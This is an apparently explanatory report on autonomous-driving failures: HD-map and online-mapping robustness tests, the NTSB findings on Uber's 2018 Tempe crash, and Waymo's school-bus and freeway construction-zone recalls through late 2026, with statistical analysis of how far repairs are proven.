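All three models scored lower on unfamiliar streets with clear images than on familiar streets with disturbed ones, so the change of place lowered their scores more than the simulated weather and faults did. With disturbed images, MapTracker kept 69 per cent of its score on familiar streets and 66 per cent on unfamiliar ones. A test on familiar streets may therefore give a fair estimate of the percentage loss on unfamiliar ones, but it greatly overstates the quality of the map that remains.

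The lidar figures are probably too favourable because these tests disturb only the camera images. When Hao and colleagues tested lidar-only models, simulated snow cut scores by more than 80 per cent. The results also average 24 conditions, so they do not show how well a model performs in snow on an unfamiliar road, or on any particular rare layout.

Zheng and colleagues tested how models handle errors in camera calibration, the record of each camera's position and direction, on separate streets. With the largest position errors, a conventional model fell from 26.7 to 7.5 mAP on nuScenes, while MapLightning stayed at 35.3. MapLightning never uses the calibration data, so these errors could not affect its score. If a knock moved a camera, its images would also change, and MapLightning might then do worse.

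### Stored maps and changed roads

One remedy is the high-definition (HD) map that many driving systems already carry. It records lane lines, crossings and road edges to within centimetres, including lanes that trucks or snow hide from the sensors, but the car must locate itself on the map to use it. *MapGCLR* (2026) describes HD maps as still highly relevant for planning but expensive to build and maintain, because they require regular surveys with specially equipped vehicles and some manual labelling.

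Some researchers give the stored map to the online mapping network as an extra input. PriorDrive, for example, uses a noisy HD map and a simpler navigation map. Kim and colleagues report that it scored 80.5 on the usual nuScenes split and 42.5 when the training and test streets were separate. It beat MapTracker, which uses cameras alone, by only 4.4 and 2.2 points. An accurate map might well have helped more.

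Aerial photographs are a cheaper alternative. On the same separate streets, Lengerer and colleagues' model reached 54.7 mAP, compared with 40.3 for MapTracker. Most of the gain came from crossings, where AP rose from 45.9 to 73.7, while lane dividers improved only from 30.0 to 35.3. The photographs have to line up with the car's position, but the model's performance was stable with alignment errors of up to 0.2 metres and declined gradually beyond that.

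These models can also memorise streets, because the same photograph of a place appears in training and test. One version of ReSMap scored 78.7 on familiar streets with all six cameras blacked out. On separate streets it scored 40.1, about as good as MapTracker with working cameras.

Stored maps and photographs go out of date. Kim and colleagues warn that repainted lines or construction weaken their method, and *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) notes that methods built on stored HD maps may perform substantially worse when the map is wrong or incomplete. A temporary freeway closure can begin and end before a survey vehicle passes. A network that has memorised a street may also draw the old layout, and engineers cannot correct it as easily as a map.

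The car can check the map as it drives. *RTMap* (2025) describes a system that compares the car's own sensor data with a map built from many vehicles' data, and sorts each element as matched, outdated or new. However, a rebuilt junction is effectively an unfamiliar place, so the car has to detect the change where online mapping is weakest. If the network misses a new lane line, the old map may appear correct.

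KITScenes includes separate sets of recordings from places where the road changed after the survey, along with the old map. Researchers could use them to measure how often a model follows the outdated map when its cameras show the new layout.

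## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian where the system did not expect one

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 that drove itself along mapped routes. An operator in the driver's seat had the job of taking over in an emergency.

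The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report is an unusually detailed public record of a perception system failing in an uncommon road scene. The software was experimental and is now more than eight years old, so the case does not show how current systems perform.

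### The last six seconds

The car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour in the right of two northbound through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left, across the start of two turning lanes and then the left through lane. Street lights lit the road, and the driving system reported no sensor faults. The table uses the timeline in that report and in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* from the same investigation.

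| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Begins tracking |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
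| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. It had slowed by about 6 miles per hour on the approach, mainly for a planned right turn. The data do not show whether the car ever began the slowdown planned in the last 0.2 seconds.

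Uber supplied the data. The NTSB compared the car's recorded motion with data from Volvo's recorders and found that the two agreed. The labels and predicted paths come only from Uber's system, though they reflect poorly on the company.

### Why each new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions the system had already recorded for it, and from a goal that came with its label. An object labeled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane generally got the goal of following that lane, and an object labeled "other" got no goal.

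Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new history of positions, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. The software alternated between these two predictions, neither of which put her in front of the car.

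The pedestrian's earlier positions were enough to predict her path much better. By the NTSB's measurements, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb when radar first detected her and about 6 metres from it 1.7 seconds later, a walking speed of roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, a straight line through the two points puts her in the middle of the car's lane about 3.5 seconds after the second measurement, just before the impact. The positions are approximate, but even a crude extrapolation would have given nearly four seconds' warning.

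After the preliminary report, Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University told KJZZ (2018) that the software should have predicted the collision path earlier. It didn't need to identify the object to do that.

Consistent labelling would have helped only if the label had been "pedestrian". The software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their speed to predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. If it had consistently labelled her as a bicycle, it would probably have kept predicting that she would follow the left lane.

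At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated the pedestrian as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They therefore defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began.

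If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour (19.3 metres per second), and its recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car's stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its deceleration. At the software's limit of 7 m/s², that is about 27 metres, so the software could not have stopped the car in time. But local police found that the car could brake at an average of 9 m/s² on that road, which gives about 21 metres. In theory, immediate full braking would have stopped the car just short of Herzberg, although real brakes need a moment to take effect.

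The car covered about 19 of the 22 metres during the one-second delay. Braking immediately within Uber's own limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to between 30 and 35 miles per hour, but it would not have prevented the collision.

### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

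The contributing factors were mostly Uber's safety practices. The company assessed risk poorly, did little to supervise its operators and had no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two.

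The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that the division had a technical team for system safety but no formal safety plan and no separate operational safety division. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine.

Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine also contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

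The NTSB included the software's design in its findings but did not name it in its statement of probable cause. It found that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated, that the system might fail to classify a pedestrian crossing away from a junction or to predict her path. It also found that the restrictions on emergency braking had increased the danger. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that the contributing factors should have included the driving system's own faults. One listed factor, "inadequate risk assessment", covers some of those faults, but only indirectly.

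The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no way to choose between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its automatic braking would have avoided hitting her in 17, by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour.

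Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it is weak evidence that the Volvo would have recognised her. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, is better evidence. Thatcham reconstructed the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard 2017 XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

### Rare data or an engineering choice

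The NTSB's reports do not give the number of people pushing bicycles in Uber's training data, so it is impossible to tell how rare such examples were. Rarity is still a plausible reason for the unstable labels. Seen from the side, someone pushing a bicycle appears with wheels, like a cyclist, but has the height and speed of a pedestrian, and a network trained on few such examples could easily switch between labels.

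Pedestrians were also scarce on that stretch of road. In a one-day count three months later, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, compared with a daily average of 16,800 northbound vehicles. A nearby musical event probably raised the pedestrian count, and the figures do not show how many people crossed the road.

Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its operator training covered such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them on the road, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB's account and "occasionally" according to another. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If they had encountered someone crossing this way on only one trip in a thousand, the company would have had about 50 recordings from that route alone.

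Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections. A team that set its priorities by how often a scene appears in driving data would badly underrate the importance of detecting pedestrians who cross there.

*NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post by PBL to a system safety mailing list, argues that a proper search for hazards would have exposed the software's unsuitable categories. PBL finds it hard to believe that the software had no category for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software did have a category for pedestrians, but it did not assign them the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk.

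The NTSB's account of why the system did not apply the "pedestrian" label is not quite consistent. One passage attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but another says the software could label pedestrians anywhere and used crosswalks only to assign them goals. If the second is right, the crosswalk rule explains the poor prediction but not the wrong labels, which may have resulted from too few training examples.

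More training examples might therefore have prevented the crash by producing a steady "pedestrian" label in time. But the wrong labels did so much harm because engineers had chosen to discard an object's history when its label changed, delay emergency braking and switch off Volvo's system. More data would not have changed those choices, and the braking delay was a failure of decision-making rather than perception. Thatcham's test also suggests that an ordinary production car of the time could have detected the pedestrian. On this evidence, engineering choices explain more of the outcome than the rarity of the scene does.

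### What Uber changed and what the NTSB could check

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had made changes to each part of the sequence:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it could brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.
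- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on, because Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority.
- Each car carried two operators again, and a camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

The main evidence for the software changes is a simulation that Uber ran itself, using the sensor data from the crash and a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which would have left ample room to stop.

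The NTSB attributes this simulation result to Uber and describes no independent run of the software. The new version also included other changes, so the simulation can't show which of them made the difference. The engineers had also known about this scene for months. A better test would have used many recordings, none of them used in the redesign, of people crossing with bicycles, carts or strollers.

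Uber also said that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms, which were the original reason for the delay. This statement applied only to speeds of up to 25 miles per hour.

The organisational changes were easier to document. For instance, Uber gave the NTSB records of drug tests, which it had previously done only sporadically. The NTSB described Uber's new safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks, as still "in its infancy" in May 2019, and Uber expected to need four or five years to implement it fully. The NTSB concluded that the plan and the closer supervision of operators had begun to address the deficiencies.

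In late 2019, when the NTSB adopted its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A car needs about three times as much distance to brake from 45 miles per hour as from 25, so safe driving on that loop would have been weak evidence that the repair worked under the conditions of the crash.

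## Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

After the Tempe crash, Uber could test its repaired software only on recorded data and a slow one-mile loop. Waymo, whose robotaxis have no human driver, installed a repair for encounters with stopped school buses in about 3,000 cars on public roads in November 2025, and cameras on school buses then recorded some of the results. During a stop, which usually lasts about a minute, the bus's red lights flash, a stop sign called the stop arm folds out from its side, and children get on or off. Passing the bus then is illegal in all 50 US states, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026).

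### The first reports from Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front corner of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and drove away along its left side, past the stop arm. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident and opened an investigation by NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, on 17 October. NHTSA knew of only this incident, from a media report, but thought it highly likely that there had been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

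Schools had already recorded several cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* counts six in Atlanta between May and 11 November 2025. In at least three, the car crossed a double yellow line to get around the bus. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, the Austin Independent School District in Texas counted 19 since the start of the school year. In one case, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car drove on while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

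School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The cameras probably explain part of the city's high count of illegal passes. A city without them could have the same problem and not know it.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had a better fix. Waymo refused because it believed its recent software changes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told The Verge that Waymo would lose only about an hour and a half a day by pausing. The district had asked for more than eight hours, though Waymo could have offered a shorter pause. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated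 vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that the company was gambling with the lives of children who had not chosen to ride in a Waymo car and got nothing in return for the risk.

### How the cars came to move off

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes the following sequence:

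1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do, and calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another "priority vehicle".
3. A feature meant to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles then outweighed the need to stay still.
4. The car drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading.

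The problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. The new predictions triggered that existing feature in a situation where it had previously stayed inactive.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why its cars were passing more stopped school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. Waymo owns all the cars, so they all had the correction before it filed the recall. The recall put the repair on the public record and included no further changes.

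This explanation probably covers only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the two school districts had counted 25 incidents by 20 November. Atlanta's first incident was in May, three months before the August release. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates Austin's first to the opening week of classes in August, before most cars had that release. Some cars must therefore have passed buses for another reason, which correcting this one feature might not fix.

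### Whether this was a perception failure

In the sequence Waymo describes, the car detected the bus and yielded to it. The error that followed was a decision failure, like driving on past a burning vehicle that the software has registered. The software made a wrong prediction, and its planner then moved the car based on that prediction. Adding photographs of school buses to the training data would not have corrected the error.

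The feature makes sense for most buses. A car blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out should get out of the way. But a school bus with its stop arm out is staying put, and the law requires the car to stay where it is. Waymo's filing lists both public buses and school buses as examples of priority vehicles, without specifying which the engineers mainly had in mind. A rule that suits moving buses and city buses will be right in most encounters with a bus, so it could score very well on average even if it is wrong whenever children are crossing.

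School buses are fairly common but stopped ones are rare, so counting the school buses in a dataset would not expose the gap. The nuScenes benchmark has a similar problem when it merges children with adults, but merging stopped and moving school buses combines cases that call for opposite actions.

Waymo wrote in the filing that the "full sensor suite" for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" while its cars passed the buses. Working sensors do not necessarily detect every child. A bus hides a child walking around its front from both lidar and cameras until the last moment. The duty to wait protects children in this situation, because a car travelling at 20 miles per hour reaches a child who steps out five metres ahead in just under 0.6 seconds, too little time to stop even with a perfect detector.

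### Violations after the remedy

In its letter of 20 November, Austin complained of five violations since Waymo announced its update on 5 November. These are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, School Transportation News put the Austin total at 24 violations.

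The best-documented case is from 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March, reconstructs it partly from video. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils on a street with two through lanes in each direction. Three human drivers passed in the lane beside the bus. The Waymo software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a fifth human driver followed.

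This differs from the fault in the recall, in which a car moved because it seemed to be blocking someone. Here, the car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. The question also suggests that the software had low confidence about whether the signals were on, which would be a weakness in perception, although the software might send the question routinely. In February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded to concerns at a Senate hearing by saying that the company was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns. The need for those data suggests that the cars did not yet recognise every bus's signals reliably.

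A remote answer also has to be extremely reliable before a car should act on it. Suppose that passing a loading bus does $H$ times as much harm as waiting for no reason. Moving off is then the better choice only if the probability that the signals are on is below

$$\frac{1}{1+H}.$$

If $H$ is 1,000, the car should go only when that probability is below about 0.1 per cent. Since waiting does so little harm, a second check would have been worthwhile.

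Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reports that the NTSB has since added at least one more case, from 25 March, to its investigation. The agency's preliminary report does not give a probable cause.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district's police issued Waymo 25 tickets between August and early March, and that the company paid each one on time. Hafezizadeh credits the bus cameras with reducing repeat offences among drivers in general. A ticket can persuade a person to drive differently, but robotaxis in a fleet share software and keep making the same mistake until engineers change that software.

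### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a past recall fixed the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's reason: "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the repair failed, but if it does, it could ask for a new or wider recall.

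NHTSA says most incidents came after the repair, but in the school districts' public counts, most came before it. At least 14 of the Austin violations and all six in Atlanta came before Waymo finished installing the repair, and no more than about a dozen of those made public in Austin came after. NHTSA therefore probably counted later incidents that the districts never announced, perhaps from Waymo's own reports. Outsiders cannot check this because NHTSA marked both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

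The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if a clear majority of them happened after it. The faulty release was in most cars for only about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, while the following year contained perhaps 35 weeks of school. If 40 incidents happened before that date and 60 after it, the weekly rate would have dropped from 4.4 to 1.7. The repair would then have prevented more than half of the incidents expected at the earlier rate, but a serious problem would have remained.

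Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has "received no citations since March 2026", according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Both claims could be true, since the November repair may have been inadequate and changes in the following months may have worked better.

### A good crash record and a recurring failure

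Waymo has also pointed to its overall safety record, claiming 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Peña told KSAT, a San Antonio television station, that Waymo has "twelve times fewer" such crashes, which is the same claim in another form (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

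Waymo produced these figures itself. NPR, which discloses that it receives financial support from Waymo's sister company Google, reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the broader claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Those analyses do not confirm the exact figure for pedestrians.

Even if the figures are right, Waymo vehicles could still have a serious weakness at school buses. The table gives made-up counts of crashes that injure pedestrians over the same distance.

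| Place | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| At stopped school buses | 1 | 3 |
| Everywhere else | 99 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 8 |

Waymo's driverless cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes overall but three times as many at school buses. Encounters with school buses are too rare to have much effect on the overall figure.

The number of school buses passed illegally is a much better early measure of the danger than the number of children hurt, because crashes of this kind are too rare to measure for a single fleet. The Verge cites an NHTSA count of 61 deaths from illegal passing between 2000 and 2023, or about two and a half a year nationwide. Waymo reports no collisions from the fault in the recall, so those incidents do not appear in its crash figures. A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but NHTSA is investigating that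 crash separately.

Peña also told KSAT that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers often pass stopped buses illegally. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* compares Waymo's first 19 violations in Austin with more than 6,700 school-bus citations that the district had mailed since August, so Waymo accounted for roughly one in 350. Its cars were about a third as likely as the average driver to pass a stopped bus if they made up one in 100 of the vehicles that met one, but almost three times as likely if they made up one in 1,000. These figures are mostly from before the update, so testing Peña's claim would require the same comparison for the months after it.

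Calculating Waymo's failure rate requires knowing how often its cars encounter stopped school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle. It also asked how the company detects the buses and what role its remote assistants play.

### How many clean encounters prove a repair

Suppose a repaired car meets $n$ stopped school buses and waits correctly every time. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

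$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With any higher failure rate, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance.

| Encounters without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
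| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A test of 300 encounters without a failure rules out only failure rates above 1 per cent. A car that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 74 per cent chance of completing that test without a mistake. If a fleet of such cars met 10,000 stopped buses a week, it would illegally pass about ten of them. A single failure in a test of $n$ encounters raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$.

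Waymo wrote in its recall filing that it installed the correction after "successful validation", but did not state how many encounters the validation covered. The December test in the car park was probably too small to prove much, and its encounters were not independent, since they involved the same seven buses in one place on one day. The car park also might not have reproduced the traffic that made the software treat the car as an obstruction.

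The same rule works for time. With no violations in $T$ weeks, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about $3/T$ a week. Between late March and early November 2026 there were roughly 20 weeks of school, allowing for the summer holidays. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025, which would give 30 over 20 weeks. If there were none, the upper bound would be 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. That would be strong evidence of a large improvement in Austin, but it would not show that the problem had gone.

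However, Waymo claims only that it received no citations, and a car can pass a stopped bus without getting one. In Atlanta, the courts cannot process tickets for driverless cars, so an officer who sees one break a traffic law has to write a report instead. The police do mail Waymo notices of violation with a $1,000 fine. The calculation for Austin also assumes that the city's cameras recorded violations as reliably after March as before, and that Waymo's cars encountered stopped buses just as often.

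## Closed lanes, flooded roads and poor visibility in 2025 and 2026

Waymo began driving passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Most freeway driving is monotonous, with wide lanes and hardly any pedestrians. The difficult scenes are mostly temporary, such as a coned-off lane or a police car holding back traffic. Waymo changed how its cars handle freeway closures three times between April and November 2026, and after each change the cars drove into closed lanes again.

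### Closed ramps and coned lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone. Waymo cars entered construction zones five more times on 19 April. Waymo reported these events on 17 June in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), writing that its cars "did not recognize" the signs. The closures were planned, so a good list of roadworks could have kept the cars away even if their software missed every sign.

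Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The Phoenix closures had used ramp signs rather than cones across a lane, so the April measures may have worked for the problem they addressed.

The company then stopped freeway rides again. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade says he and his fiancée were in a Waymo car in May when it drove through a construction zone. He remembers construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

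The 13 entries in the filing happened on only three dates. Cars in one fleet run the same software and often choose the same route, so if one car enters a closure, the next probably will too. Thirteen entries at a few closures therefore provide less information about the failure rate than 13 at separate closures would, but they do show that one weakness can send several cars towards the same road workers on the same day.

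Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June. In the amended filing of 2 July that NHTSA published, Waymo writes that it began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to improve the recognition of construction zones, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be in one. It also changed how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also introduced procedures for avoiding planned roadworks and gave its remote assistants more ways to help cars that had entered them.

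### Recognition and priorities

In the June filing, Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. The first cause is a decision failure and the second a perception failure, and the "and/or" leaves open whether one or both occurred.

A simplified planner shows how the two interact. Suppose a car approaches a hazard in its own lane and could move into the next lane, which may be closed. Let $q$ be the probability that the software assigns to the lane being closed, $C$ the harm of entering a closed lane and $H$ the harm of staying behind the hazard. If an open lane does no harm, the planner changes lanes when

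$$qC < H.$$

In the table, the lane really is closed and $H$ is 10, so the planner makes the wrong choice in every row.

| Software's probability that the lane is closed | Harm assigned to a closed lane | Expected harm of moving over | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | Recognition |
| 100% | 8 | 8 | Priorities |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | Both |

In the last row, either repair alone is enough. Raising the probability to 90 per cent makes the expected harm 18, and raising the harm of a closed lane to 100 makes it 40. Such a case has no single cause, which may be why Waymo did not name one. Waymo's real planner is certainly more complicated, but it was sensible to repair both parts, as the company tried to do in June.

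### Why temporary layouts are difficult

A cone is easy to recognise, but its meaning depends on the cones around it. If cones stand 30 metres apart, the gaps between them are several car lengths long, so a planner that treats cones only as objects to avoid will find plenty of free space between them. To stay out of the closed lane, it has to treat the row as a boundary.

The other evidence is often misleading. Old lane lines may still lead into the closed lane, and a stored map will show that lane as open until someone updates it. Knutsson, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, also notes how quickly lanes, cones and signs change in construction zones.

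The rarity of closed lanes adds to the problem. Cones also stand on shoulders and travel on trucks. Suppose one stretch of lane in 1,000 is closed, and the sensors are 100 times as likely to record a particular pattern of cones beside a closed lane as beside an open one. Recording that pattern raises the odds that the lane is closed from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Avoiding the lane is then better only if entering a closed lane does more than about 11 times as much harm as staying behind the hazard. The same frequency effect moves a classifier's boundary into a rare class, and good priorities can partly make up for it.

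Police control is even harder. An officer's gesture has no fixed shape, may apply to one driver and not the next, and overrides the traffic lights. In a traffic break, police vehicles drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. Slow vehicles and flashing lights are both common in road data. A car normally overtakes a slow vehicle when it has room, but in a traffic break it should stay behind the police vehicles.

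### The failures of October and November

The reported incidents resumed on 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo returned to freeways. In its next recall filing, Waymo listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company said none caused a collision or an injury.

If there were no incidents over the summer, the June update would have looked successful for more than three months. The later failures could have come from more freeway driving, different roadworks or new software. Without knowing how many closures the cars encountered, we can't tell whether the June update lowered the failure rate or whether the rate later rose.

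Two incidents attracted most of the attention. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. Rivers writes that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a filing that says Waymo changed its system on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On 9 November, three of its cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The incidents dated 5 and 9 November both involved three cars, so some reports may describe one event under two dates. But the later date comes from Waymo's own filing, and an entry on that date means that the limits introduced three days earlier did not prevent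 it.

The filing describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked the lanes and that a car could keep driving fast after entering one. The June update should have slowed the car in that situation, but the slowdown worked only if the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A car that fails to recognise a closure at the entrance may well fail inside it too, so the slowdown adds little protection if it relies on the same evidence the car missed at the entrance.

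Reports also differ on how many cars the November recalls cover. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, cites one report that gives the number as 3,871, but that figure is from the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driving on freeways without a driver. Recall 26E086, filed on 19 November for closed freeway lanes, covers 4,488 cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Recall 26E087, filed the same day, covers the same number.

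### The California order

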